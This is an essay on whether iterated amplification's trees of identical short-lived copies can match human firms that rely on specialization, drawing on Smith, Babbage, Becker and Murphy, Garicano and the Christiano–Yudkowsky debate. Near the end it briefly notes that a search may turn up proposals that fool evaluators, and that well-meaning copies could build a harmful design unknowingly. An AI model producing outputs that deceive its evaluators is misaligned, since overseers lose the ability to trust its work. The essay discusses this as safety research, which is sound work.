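# Specialization and the division of labor: can trees of identical copies match human organizations?

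## The tree of copies and the argument from specialization

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system to answer questions too hard for any one person to answer or check. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described it in a series of posts and a 2018 paper. It relies on the hypothesis that many copies of one limited reasoner, each working briefly on a piece of a question, can together match or outperform an expert.

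Firms and laboratories seem to show that people with limited abilities can do great things together, but the people in a firm are not copies of one another. They have spent years becoming accountants or welders, and many of them know things about a customer or a machine that nobody else knows. Economists call the splitting of work among different workers the division of labor. Specialization is a worker's lasting concentration on a few tasks, with skill and knowledge that others lack. If most of a firm's strength comes from specialization, firms may be a poor guide to what a crowd of identical copies can do.

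### Hugh and his copies

The idealized form of the proposal is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. So the copy of Hugh inside the machine can consult another copy, who can consult another. The result is an amplification tree, a branching structure of questions and subquestions in which each copy is a node.

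*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrates how the tree works with a comparison of two designs for a city's transit system. Suppose Hugh has to say which design costs less over thirty years. He doesn't know, so he asks what each design costs to build, what each costs to maintain per year, and what interest the city pays on its debt. Three copies of Hugh take one question each. The copy with the construction question may split it again, asking one copy to find comparable projects and another to work out how this project differs from them. The copy with the interest question looks up the rate and replies.

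Suppose the answers are that design A costs $900 million to build and $20 million a year to maintain, design B costs $600 million and $40 million, and the city borrows at 4 percent (the figures are invented). At that rate, thirty yearly payments are worth about 17.3 times one payment today. The total is then about $1,246 million for A and $1,292 million for B, so Hugh answers "A". At 6 percent the multiplier falls to about 13.8, and B is cheaper by about $25 million. The copy that compares the totals doesn't need to know that the designs involve trains.

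Decomposition means splitting a question into subquestions whose answers combine into an answer to the original, and it has to stop somewhere. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, points out that if Hugh only passes each question along, the tree grows forever and does no work. It stops growing if Hugh answers whatever he can and splits only what is too complicated. Vaniver adds that a tree working on a mathematical conjecture could prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches, because the copies of Hugh in each branch don't know what the others have done.

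That waste follows from what a node is. Each node starts with all of Hugh's knowledge and his blind spots. It has a fixed amount of time and the text of its parent's question and its children's answers. It ends once it has replied, and anything it learned is lost unless it went into the reply. It can't practice a task for a year or get to know a client. It also has no contact with the world unless the designers provide it. Versions differ on this, and an early definition by Christiano, quoted in *Epistemology of HCH* (2021), allows programming, experimentation and conversation over a few days. In every version, all nodes start with the same knowledge and skill, so each is a generalist copy.

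In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, Alex Zhu (2018) distinguishes weak HCH, the process just described, from strong HCH, in which copies can also message one another directly and use a shared external memory. On some readings, a parent can also return to a copy it has consulted before, so that copy could build up experience. Zhu asks how people who know no calculus could design a rocket. He thinks the task sounds difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, with the copies tending a growing store of notes much as ants tend a colony, though he admits to being somewhat confused about how this would work in detail. From here on, "HCH" means the weak version unless the text says otherwise.

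### Amplification, distillation and the time limit

Nobody can run HCH, because it needs an unlimited supply of Hughs and a way to freeze each one while his copies work. It serves as a target, which iterated amplification approaches by alternating two steps. In amplification, a person H receives a question, poses subquestions to a trained model X, and uses the answers to compose a reply. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for this slow composite of H and several copies of X. In distillation, they train X to predict the composite's replies, so that X alone can quickly give answers that had required the whole composite. Then H works with the improved X, and the cycle repeats.

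At first X answers at random and H ignores it, so X learns to answer only the questions H can answer unaided. In OpenAI's description, people then take slightly larger tasks and break them into pieces that the system from the previous step can already solve. If all goes well, X comes to approximate an exponentially large team of copies of H, even though training never runs more than one level of the tree at a time. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) compares this with AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go whose network learns to directly guess the moves that a slow search through future positions would choose.

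The 2018 experiments tested little beyond the training loop. Christiano and colleagues chose five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest path in a graph, and used a hand-coded algorithm instead of a person to split them up. The trained model, X, learned the tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers. But Christiano and colleagues note that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. Someone answering the question *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* still described the method as a research direction rather than an algorithm.

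Each copy has so little time mostly because X has to learn from many recorded examples of the person at work, so each example must be short. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, reports Christiano's position as one day per copy, since a month apiece would yield too few labeled cases. The toy tasks took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more. Even a modest 10,000 examples would take a little over one working year of human labor at fifteen minutes each, about forty years at a day each, and more than eight hundred years at a month each. More human labor could give each copy more time, but even a month is far short of the years a person takes to become a surgeon or a tax lawyer.

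### Why firms enter the debate

The method has not been demonstrated on real tasks, so the case for it relies on analogy. Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is that a human can coordinate several copies of X to do better than a single copy. They compare this to organizing a team of people, and observe that human organizations often outperform individuals by a wide margin, "supporting our key assumption". Cotra gives the example of a chief executive, who can produce orders of magnitude more per day by delegating to a large team than by working alone.

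Zhu goes further and argues that weak HCH could reproduce the output of any corporation. The argument is that a tree can emulate one person thinking for a long time, so it can emulate a team of such people, then a team of teams, and then a corporation, which is a team of teams of teams. This depends on the first step. A real person who thinks about metallurgy for ten years becomes a metallurgist, with habits and hunches they may never write down, while a relay of one-day copies has to get the same effect through written notes. Even if the relay works, it produces a corporation staffed by Hughs who have each thought for a long time, and to match an actual firm it must also turn those Hughs into engineers and lawyers.

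Christiano and his coauthors compare copies with human teams and list three reasons collaboration is easier for copies. The copies don't have to collaborate efficiently, since a 10 percent gain over a single copy is enough to train on. They can work one after another, so they can also handle tasks that are hard to do in parallel. And nobody has to manage incentives, politics or conflicting preferences. The list includes no advantages of human teams, and specialization is the obvious candidate.

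### The argument in steps

The objection from specialization runs like this:

1. Firms outperform individuals at many kinds of work.
2. Much of that advantage comes from members who differ in skill and in local knowledge, which the economist Friedrich Hayek described as "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place".
3. The nodes of an amplification tree do not differ from one another in any lasting way.
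4. So the success of firms overstates what HCH can do.

Hardly anyone disputes that firms outperform individuals, but they do so in two ways. One is by getting more done per day, as Cotra's executive does, and a thousand clones of the executive would achieve that too. The other is by producing work that an individual could not, as when an executive gets an opinion from a patent lawyer that the executive could not have written that day. Only the second kind of gain supports the hope that a tree can be more capable than its nodes.

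Economic theory and field studies both bear on how much of the gain comes from lasting differences. The theory offers several reasons why specialization raises output, and the field studies measure how output on the same work changes when people specialize or stop specializing. If output barely changes, the objection fails at this step.

By definition, the nodes in weak HCH do not differ in any lasting way, but starting out identical does not prevent specialization. Econlib's *Definitions and Basics*, an introductory page on the division of labor, remarks that even a society of perfect clones would develop exchange, because specialization alone makes exchange worthwhile. Those clones, however, live on and become different over time, whereas a node can differ from its neighbor only in the question and text it receives, and only until it replies. Whether a good briefing can replace experience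 is an empirical question. Relevant evidence includes experiments that give people short turns on a long problem, tests of language-model copies with assigned roles or written expertise, and the records of large teams of AI agents.

Even if all three premises are granted, the existence of specialists is not enough to establish the conclusion. The objection must also compare the gains from specialization with the losses from coordination. Firms lose a great deal to office politics and misaligned incentives, and copies of one cooperative person should lose much less. If those losses are larger than the gains from specialization, the tree can do more than firms' performance suggests. But the copies also lose time to coordination, since each must spend part of its short life reading to catch up on the problem.

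The force of the argument also depends on what the analogy is meant to support. If firms owe nine tenths of their advantage to specialization, the remaining tenth still supports the modest assumption that copies help each other *at all*. The larger hope is universality, the property that enough copies of a limited reasoner can reach any level of ability. Cotra describes a threshold of general capability above which people can eventually solve any problem, given similar assistants and as much memory and time as they need. A small gain in the first round does not establish universality. If every round of amplification adds 10 percent, fifty rounds multiply ability about 117-fold. If the gain starts at 10 percent and halves each round, ability never rises more than about 21 percent. Human institutions have kept improving for centuries, which looks like the pattern of constant gains, but their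 members specialized and trained successors.

### Three claims of different strength

People who raise this objection may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often gets cited for another.

The boldest claim is that the tree cannot do expert work, whatever its size. Yudkowsky comes close to claiming this. He supposes copies that start out knowing only arithmetic and can get as far as algebra in the single day each one lives, and he does not see how any number of them would invent an advanced optimization technique that depends on calculus. He makes an exception for copies that blindly carry out the steps of a program they do not understand. This exception is important because a tree with shared memory can in principle execute any program, so "cannot" has to mean "cannot by reasoning that the copies themselves understand". He also concedes that a civilization of long-lived Christianos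 would ease the difficulty, which suggests that the copies' short lives concern him more than their being identical.

A weaker claim is that the tree can do it, but only with an enormous amount of work. Supporters of the method partly agree. A commenter asked Christiano what ten levels of copies could do if each copy had one day and ten queries. Christiano guessed that they might get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could pass around references to large documents, and added that most people are less optimistic. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion nodes, or three million years of work, and physicists trained in the ordinary way got there in a tiny fraction of that time. The commenter replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

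Zhu reaches a still larger number, estimating that a person with an IQ of 120 who knows only arithmetic would need two billion years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He supposes that a person with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 IQ points makes the work a hundred times slower. No measurement supports the factor of a hundred. Zhu also assumes one continuous thinker who remembers last year's work, whereas a one-day copy has no such memory.

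Needing this much computation is less of a problem than it sounds, because distillation is meant to avoid it. In the toy experiments, X learned every task even though running the decompositions directly would have been inefficient. The amount of computation makes the approach fail only if, at some intermediate stage, X has nothing better to imitate than its own current output.

The weakest claim is that firms are a poor guide to the tree in either direction, because they have specialists and office politics and the tree has neither. Someone can hold this and still expect HCH to work. Facts about firms could establish this claim by themselves, but the other two claims are about the tree and need tests of trees. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano calls their dispute a disagreement about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and hopes to settle it by finding simple tasks on which their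 intuitions differ and running the experiment. A single failure by a small tree would not show whether trees cannot do the task or only need more copies. It would help to test trees of increasing size on the same task. Slowly rising scores would suggest that trees need more copies, while scores that stay flat however many copies are added would fit the boldest claim, that trees cannot do the task at all.

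## Economic theory: where the gains from specialization come from

Economists have several explanations for why people produce more when they divide up work than when each does everything. Some of the gains depend on workers having years of practice or unequal abilities, which a tree of generalist copies lacks. Others depend only on each worker staying on one job for a while, or not having to learn things they will rarely use, and copies may be able to achieve those gains too.

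### Practice and switching

Adam Smith's *Of the Division of Labor* (1776) describes a small pin factory where ten men made about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. The trade had about eighteen operations, such as drawing out the wire and grinding its top to fit the head, and each man did one to three of them. Smith thought an untrained man working alone could not make twenty pins a day, and perhaps not even one.

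That is a gap of at least 240-fold, but splitting up the work can't be the whole reason for it, because Smith's solitary workman has never learned the trade and doesn't know how to use its machinery. Smith's figures for nails give a cleaner measure of practice, because one person makes the whole nail. A blacksmith who had never made nails managed 200 or 300 bad ones a day, and one who made them as a sideline managed 800 to 1,000. Boys who had never worked at any other trade made over 2,300. So full-time nail makers made two to three times as many as part-time ones.

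A node can't get this gain, because it ends before it has practiced anything. Hugh could practice before anyone copies him, but only in a few trades. Distillation partly substitutes for practice, since it makes X fast, a little like the nail-making boys. But X can't learn a skill that the composite never showed it.

Charles Babbage (1832), in *The Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, considers nail-making an extreme case and argues that the advantage of narrow practice fades. After three or four years, he says, a worker who does several processes is not far behind one who has only ever done one. He offers no measurements, but if he is right, firms gain less from repetition than Smith believed. That helps the case for generalists, but only those who stay at work for three or four years.

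Smith also points to the time people lose when they change jobs. A weaver who farms has to walk between loom and field, and even within one workshop a man dawdles before he settles into a new task. Babbage extends this to mental work, where attention to a new subject is weak until it has had some exercise. A node never changes jobs, but it has to catch up on its problem when it starts. If that takes five minutes, a specialist who does it once loses about 1 percent of an eight-hour day, while a node that runs for fifteen minutes loses a third of its time. A person who supplies the training examples also has to switch between unrelated questions thousands of times.

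Smith's remaining explanation is that people who concentrate on one task invent machines for it. He tells of a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine, and who tied a string to the handle so that the engine would work the valve while he played. Nodes that can write programs could make tools for one another. But the boy found his shortcut after working the same valve over and over, and a node does its task only once.

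### Matching people to tasks

Babbage believed that earlier writers had missed the most important cause of the gains, which is that an employer who splits a job into parts can buy exactly as much skill as each part needs. In his figures for English pin-making, a pound of pins took about 7.7 hours of labor. Wages ranged from 4½ pence a day for the boy who spun wire for the heads to 72 pence for the man who tinned the finished pins. More than half the hours went into attaching the heads, which women did for 15 pence a day.

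Each worker earned the going rate for their own operation, and the labor in a pound of pins cost about 12.9 pence. Babbage then supposes that the tinner makes the whole pin, as fast as the team does, at the tinner's usual rate, which raises the labor cost to 46.1 pence. Babbage calls this three and three quarter times as much, although his own numbers give about 3.6. Because he holds speed constant, the saving comes entirely from differences among the workers, not from practice.

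Identical copies can't have this gain, because even a node that only adds two numbers costs as much as Hugh. A designer could give the easy questions to cheaper models, but then the nodes would no longer be copies. The waste may not matter much, since supporters of amplification already accept a lot of it. A more serious difficulty is the other half of Babbage's principle, that whoever makes the whole pin must have enough skill for its hardest operation. If Hugh can tin pins, a tree of Hughs is merely expensive, but if he can only fix heads on, a million copies of him will not finish a pin unless someone can break tinning down into steps he can do.

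Babbage tells how the French government, after the Revolution, commissioned Gaspard de Prony to produce mathematical tables, which eventually filled seventeen large volumes. Prony realized that he could not finish them in his lifetime, even with three or four skilled helpers. Then he found Smith's chapter on pin-making in a bookshop and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. Five or six of the best mathematicians in France chose the formulas. Seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics turned the formulas into numbers and checked the results. Between sixty and eighty others only added and subtracted. Nine tenths of them knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

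The trick was to work with differences. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those numbers differ by 2 each time. Anyone given just 1, 3 and 2 can continue the table for as long as they like:

- 1 + 3 = 4
- 3 + 2 = 5, and 4 + 5 = 9
- 5 + 2 = 7, and 9 + 7 = 16

They don't need to know how to multiply, or what a square is.

Amplification depends on reductions like this one, and Prony's worked on a very large scale. But the mathematicians in the top group found the reduction, not the people who did the adding, and finding it took most of the expertise in the project. In a tree, Hugh also has to do the top group's job. He can ask copies for help splitting the question, but they know no more about it than he does.

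### The cost of learning

In *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, the chapter after the one on the pin factory, Smith argued that a philosopher and a street porter differ less by nature than people suppose, and mostly through habit, custom and education. This leaves the question of why two similar people would specialize in different work.

Sherwin Rosen (1983), in *Specialization and Human Capital*, explains the gains from specialization without relying on differences in talent or improvement through practice. A skill takes the same time to learn no matter how much it is used afterward, so the return on learning it grows with use. Suppose two people each have 2,000 hours, and there are two trades that each take 500 hours to learn. If both people learn both trades, they have 2,000 working hours left between them. If each learns one trade, they have 3,000, which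 is 50 percent more, with no change in either person's speed or ability.

Babbage had part of this idea. He notes that an apprentice served five or seven years partly to repay the master for the unproductive time at the start, and that learning a single operation would shorten that time and spoil less material. Luis Garicano and Thomas Hubbard, in *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge*, later built a model of law offices driven by the same effect, increasing returns from using knowledge once someone has acquired it.

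Copies can match this gain from specialization more easily than any other, and they can do so without specializing. How fully they can match it depends on the drawbacks of specialization and on how firms get knowledge to the people who need it.

### The Becker and Murphy model

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992) models both the gains from specialization and its costs. The workers start out "intrinsically identical", which makes the model convenient for thinking about copies. Any differences between them come from how they spend their time.

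To make the product, somebody has to do every task s on a line running from 0 to 1. Output is only as high as the output of the task that lags furthest behind:

Y = min Y(s), for 0 ≤ s ≤ 1

The output of a task is the time spent working on it, T_w(s), multiplied by productivity per hour, E(s):

Y(s) = E(s)·T_w(s)

Productivity in turn depends on general knowledge, H, and on the time spent learning that particular task, T_h(s):

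E(s) = d·H^γ·T_h(s)^θ

Here d is a constant, γ measures how strongly general knowledge raises productivity, and θ measures how strongly task-specific learning raises it. The two uses of time add up to the total time for the task, T(s). The best division puts a fraction θ/(1+θ) of it into learning, and the task's output is then

Y(s) = A·H^γ·T(s)^(1+θ)

where A is a constant that depends on d and θ.

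Now let n workers share the tasks equally. Each has one unit of time and covers a fraction w = 1/n of the line, so each task gets T(s) = n units of time. A worker in a team of ten covers a tenth of the tasks and can give each one ten times as much attention as a worker who does everything. The team's output is A·H^γ·n^(1+θ). Dividing by n gives the output per worker:

B(H,n) = A·H^γ·n^θ

If θ is above zero, B keeps rising as the team grows, and everyone in the market ought to join a single team. Becker and Murphy say that this rarely happens because specialists are costly to coordinate. In larger teams people have more reason to shirk or to hold out for a bigger share. There are also more chances for work to break down because somebody passed on misleading information. They write this cost per worker as C(n), which rises with n, so net output per worker is

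y = B(H,n) − C(n)

The team should grow until one more member adds as much to the cost as to the benefit. In symbols this is B_n = C_n, where the subscript means the rate of change as n increases. For the part of the paper on economic growth, Becker and Murphy give the cost a specific form (leaving out their subscripts for time):

y = A·H^γ·n^θ − λ·n^β, with β > θ > 0

λ sets the level of coordination costs, and β sets how quickly they grow with the team. Setting the two margins equal gives the best team size:

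n* = (θ·A·H^γ / (β·λ))^(1/(β−θ))

If A = 1, H = 100 and γ = ½, then A·H^γ = 10. If also θ = ½, β = 1 and λ = 1, then n* = (0.5 × 10)² = 25.

| Team size | Output per worker before coordination | Coordination cost per worker | Net output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 49 | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

At 25 workers, one more member adds 1 to the benefit per worker and 1 to the cost, so 25 is the best size. If λ falls by half, the best team grows to 100 and net output per worker doubles to 50. If general knowledge rises fourfold instead, the best team also grows to 100 and net output per worker reaches 100, compared with 75 if the team had stayed at 25. Becker and Murphy use this link between knowledge and team size to explain why specialization has grown along with knowledge. They estimate that at most 15 percent of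 physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 percent in the United States when they were writing.

In weak HCH, a node can't carry what it learns about a task to the next case, which most closely matches θ = 0 in the model. Output per worker before coordination costs (B) is then the same at every team size (n), so the best team has one member. Becker and Murphy make this point about any case where B doesn't depend on n.

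The value of θ also affects how much copies gain from having no office politics, which lowers their coordination costs. With θ at ½, halving the coordination cost doubled net output. With θ at zero, halving it raises the lone worker's net output only from 9 to 9.5. In this model, lower coordination costs are a large advantage for a team of specialists but do very little for a team with no different skills to combine.

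However, the model doesn't show that trees are useless. Becker and Murphy assume that one worker could make the whole product alone, only less productively. A node with one day can't answer a question that needs a month of thought, so a tree has to split the question to answer it. Christiano and colleagues also don't need high output per copy, because they only need the group to beat one copy. The model does imply that if large firms have higher output per worker because of θ, their higher output is weak evidence of how a large tree would perform. Field studies would have to measure how big θ is in real firms.

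Coordination costs also depend on how people divide the work. Becker and Murphy observe that historians who each covered only a few years would know those years better. But events in one year depend on the years around it, so each historian would constantly have to consult several others. Longer, more self-contained periods reduce the need for consultation. Work in a tree can also be divided into self-contained pieces, but each piece must be small enough for one node to handle in its short lifetime, unless that node splits it again.

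### Garicano's hierarchy of knowledge

Becker and Murphy's workers divide up tasks, while Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) considers how a firm should divide up knowledge. In his model, workers face some problems that are common and some that are rare. They learn to solve the common ones and pass those they can't solve to someone who knows more, who can pass them higher if necessary. It would be wasteful for every worker to learn to solve the rare problems, but fifty workers together meet enough of them to keep one expert busy.

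An example with invented numbers shows how the gain arises. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve 80 percent of the problems that come up. An expert can solve 95 percent, including all the ones workers can solve, and spends a tenth of a day on each problem passed on, solved or not. Fifty workers pass on ten problems a day, which fills the expert's time. Together, the 51 people solve 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 problems a day. If all 51 were workers on their own, they would solve 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, so the hierarchy adds about 16 percent.

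If the person at the top knows the same 80 percent as everybody else, nobody in the team can solve the ten problems passed up each day. The team solves 50 × 0.8 = 40 problems, slightly fewer than if everyone had worked separately, because the person at the top spends the day on problems they can't solve. Adding a second layer of people with the same knowledge would make the result worse.

In Garicano's model, workers either know a solution or don't, so passing a problem to someone with the same knowledge doesn't help. Real people also make mistakes and run out of time, and then an equal can help by checking the work or taking half of it.

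An amplification tree passes questions down instead of up, and always to copies with the same knowledge, so the gain must come from splitting an unfamiliar problem into familiar pieces. Suppose every problem a copy can't solve splits into three, and each piece has the same 80 percent chance of being familiar as any new problem. With one level of copies below, the chance of solving a problem is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8³, or about 90 percent. A second level raises it to about 95 percent and a third to about 97. With enough levels it approaches 100 percent and exceeds the success rate of Garicano's expert, although no copy can solve more than 80 percent of problems alone.

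If each copy can solve only 60 percent of the pieces itself, the same calculation gives success rates of 60, 69 and then 73 percent as the tree deepens, and levels off near 82 percent. The rate levels off because each split leaves an average of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 unsolved pieces, so they can multiply, whereas at 80 percent it leaves 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and they die out. This is one way to understand Cotra's threshold of general capability.

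The weak point is the assumption that pieces of a hard problem are like new problems drawn at random. If a problem needs a patent lawyer, one of its pieces will probably need one too, for example to know how courts tend to read a certain kind of claim. If every hard problem keeps such a piece however many times it is split, the tree stays at 80 percent. Splitting the work did remove the hard part of making Prony's tables, at least once the mathematicians had chosen the formulas, but there is no reason to expect this of all problems.

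Hierarchies also affect what workers learn, which matters for the first step of the objection, that firms outperform individuals. In the model in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005), less skilled people who can ask for directions acquire less knowledge than they would in isolation, while more skilled people spread their knowledge over large teams. Babbage reports an extreme case from watchmaking, which had 102 branches, each with its own apprentices. Only the watch-finisher, who put the parts together, could work in any branch other than his own. Comparing a firm with one of its employees working alone therefore overstates the firm's advantage, because the employee might have been a better generalist with nobody to ask.

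### When a skill can be copied

Garicano's hierarchy makes sense because training people is expensive. If all 51 people in the example knew 95 percent of the problems, they would solve 48.45 a day, about one more than the team with a single expert. That gain wouldn't justify training fifty more experts. But if a firm could train one person and copy the result into the other fifty for free, it should, and it would no longer need a separate expert.

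The example of the two trades makes the same point on a larger scale. If 1,000 workers have 2,000 hours each and each trade takes 500 hours to learn, generalists who all learn both trades have 1 million working hours left, and specialists who learn one have 1.5 million. If instead one worker spends 1,000 hours learning both trades and is then copied 999 times, with every copy ready to start, the group has 1,999,000 working hours, a third more than the specialists. Firms specialize partly because people can't copy what they know, so on this account judging trees by the standard of a firm of specialists makes them look weaker than they are.

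This is a good reply to the argument that generalists must be inferior because firms specialize, but it is less help in acquiring the skill in the first place. Someone had to spend the 1,000 hours, and a real person can do that only so many times. Twenty trades with a five-year apprenticeship each would take Hugh a hundred years. Becker and Murphy think that because human capacity is limited, it gets harder to add to one person's knowledge as the total grows. This limit may be much looser for the AI systems that amplification is meant for, since a model trained on the work of many people can start with far more breadth than Hugh. But copying a model adds no skills beyond those it gained in training. If the original can solve 80 percent of problems, every copy can solve only the same 80 percent.

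Copying doesn't merge skills either. If one copy learned metallurgy and another learned tax law, a designer could make a thousand of each, but would have to train a copy further for it to know both. A firm also depends on Hayek's local knowledge, some of which changes from day to day, so somebody has to keep collecting it before it can be copied.

In amplification, whatever X learns in one round of distillation is available throughout the tree in the next, so it only has to be learned once. But for X to acquire a metallurgist's judgment this way, a group without a metallurgist must first produce the answers a metallurgist would give.

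## Can short-lived copies rebuild an expert's skill?

A group without a metallurgist could fail to give a metallurgist's answers for two reasons. Its members may not live long enough to learn metallurgy, however many of them there are. Or they may start with some of the skill, because Hugh had it, but lose it when they divide up a job. Critics have given detailed examples of both problems, and some of the hardest come from Christiano himself.

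### Learning what no copy knows

In 2016 Christiano imagined asking a tree of copies for a very good textbook on general relativity. Each copy works for one day, and none has ever studied calculus. There may be nothing a person could read in a day that would take them from no calculus to general relativity, so the natural plan, in which at least one copy learns the theory and then writes the book, may fail. In that case the copies must write sentences that explain the theory correctly, although none of them understands it. Christiano said this sounded like a hard problem.

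He sounded more hopeful when he later guessed, under the username paulfchristiano, that ten levels of copies might be enough. The commenter who had asked for the guess then asked what a typical day would be like for people at different levels of the tree, and nobody replied. An answer would have to explain how someone who has one day and doesn't know what a derivative is would work with a sentence about curved space.

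In the engineering example in Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, one-day copies have to invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, to reduce its errors. The slope of the error shows which way to move each weight, and the Hessian is a table of how every slope changes with every weight. For a million weights, the table has a trillion entries. Hessian-free methods compute how the slopes change in one chosen direction without writing the table down.

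Yudkowsky admits that Hessian-free optimization had already gone out of use, but he wanted an example with no everyday metaphor. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubts that any metaphor would explain Hessian-free optimization well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design.

Carrying out the method is much easier than inventing it. Suppose there is one weight, w, and the error is w³. The slope is 12 at w = 2 and 12.1203 at w = 2.01. A copy that knows only arithmetic can subtract one slope from the other and divide by 0.01 to get 12.03, close to the slope's true rate of change at w = 2, which is 12. With a million weights, the copies repeat this calculation a million times.

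Christiano replies to examples like this that copies can divide up formal knowledge. If a theory says that the world satisfies two conditions, A and B, one copy can be responsible for A and another for B, and a third can ask each of them whether an observation fits. He thinks the same method works for anything people can formalize. He sees intuition as a faster way to reach conclusions that people could also work out from the formal rules, so a tree with plenty of time could manage without it.

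That explains how a tree could use calculus, but not how it would invent it. For creative insight, Christiano suggests a search in which copies propose many ideas and other copies evaluate them. This works better the earlier the evaluators can recognize a good idea. Suppose an invention takes six correct choices in a row, and a copy has a one in ten chance of making each. If copies can't check any choice until the invention is complete, about one attempt in a million succeeds. If they can check each choice as they go, it takes about ten tries per choice, or sixty in all. But a large part of expertise is recognizing a promising half-finished idea, and the copies may lack that ability too. Christiano also warns that a powerful search may turn up proposals that fool the evaluators.

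The copies could also succeed by running a program that none of them understands. Yudkowsky compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies by following written rules for handling Chinese symbols. He objects that if nobody in the tree understands what the tree is designing, the copies' good intentions give no protection against a harmful design. Christiano agrees that well-meaning copies can carry out a harmful process without knowing it, and he wants a tree whose abilities grow without that happening.

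In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one defender of amplification thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break tasks like inventing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without acting as "human transistors". The defender expected good demonstrations within one or two years, though not complete ones for tasks that hard. When another commenter asked two years later whether the demonstrations had appeared, the defender replied that work on easier physics questions was making reasonable progress, but much more slowly than hoped.

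### Ramanujan's flashes of insight

Alex Zhu raised a similar doubt, using the example of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for reaching results in sudden flashes. Christiano hopes that HCH could work out anything an AI system has worked out. Zhu asked how this could hold for a theorem-proving system that reasoned the way Ramanujan did. He accepted that explicit steps are enough to check Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have verified most of them, but he didn't see why explicit steps should be able to produce those results.

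A commenter replied that the flashes are less mysterious than they look, citing one of the best-known stories, in which Ramanujan hears a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n. The puzzle is to find a house x where the numbers on its left add up to the same total as the numbers on its right. On a street of eight houses the answer is 6, because 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 and 7 + 8 both make 15. Ramanujan said he knew as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on.

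The algebra behind his remark is short. The two totals are equal when

x² = n(n+1)/2

Multiplying both sides by 8 and adding 1 gives

(2n+1)² − 8x² = 1

This is a Pell equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions. The commenter thinks an experienced mathematician could see the connection in about a minute. Continued fractions were also a major theme of Ramanujan's work.

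The story about the number 1729 has a similar explanation. When the mathematician G. H. Hardy called it dull, Ramanujan answered that it is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). He had already written this in a notebook before he came to Cambridge. Bruce Berndt, who has proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

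This is partly good news for amplification, because it suggests Ramanujan's insights came from steps other people can follow. But the commenter also says people start to see such connections quickly after hundreds or thousands of hours in one area of mathematics, and a node doesn't have those hours. A tree could replace some of that experience with a catalog. If the catalog lists 200 standard types of equation, 200 copies can each try to turn the puzzle into a different one, and the copy assigned the Pell equation will succeed. The catalog doesn't help when the right type isn't in it, and Ramanujan's most admired work was new to the mathematicians around him.

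The amount of computation HCH would need is another difficulty. Christiano assumed that HCH could match what another computation had learned by using some fixed multiple of that computation's steps. A different commenter suspected that HCH would have to reverse engineer the theorem prover, and that the steps this took could grow much faster than the size of the computation. To match a computation of a billion steps, HCH would need 100 billion steps if the fixed multiple were 100, but a billion billion if the number of steps grew with the square of the computation's size.

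### A skill stored in one brain

In those examples the copies lack a skill from the start, but Christiano also described a skill that Hugh has and a tree of Hughs can't fully use. In his example, a person's brain contains a random function, f. Someone reads out a string of zeros and ones, one digit per second, and at the end the person replies 0 or 1. The reply to each possible string is random, as if decided by its own coin toss. Nobody, including the person, can find out the reply to a string without going through the whole string.

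Now suppose the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, so no copy can hear more than N digits. If N is 2, the copies can report f(0), f(1), f(00), f(01), f(10) and f(11). Someone with a table of those six values could do everything the tree can do with f, no matter how many copies it has.

The tree can't use the table to find f(101). One copy can hear 10 and report f(10), and another can hear 01 and report f(01), but the toss for 101 was independent of both those tosses. The tree can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. Adding copies doesn't help, because they look up the same six values. Another round of amplification doesn't help either, because the system from the previous round contains no information about f beyond the table, and the people who work with it still hear only two digits. For any N, the table has 2^(N+1) − 2 entries, and none of them gives any information about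 the value of f for a string of length N + 1.

Christiano calls a limit like this an obstruction. It divides the possible policies (rules for what to do in each situation) into a lower and a higher group, where amplification can't make any policy in the lower group as good as any in the higher group.

The obstruction depends on f having no structure. Suppose instead that the person says 1 when a string has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For 101, one copy gets 10 and answers 1, another gets the last digit and answers 1, and a third combines the two odd counts into an even one and answers 0. Copies can handle a string of any length this way. Real skills presumably have some parts that copies can work out piece by piece and others that require the whole input at once.

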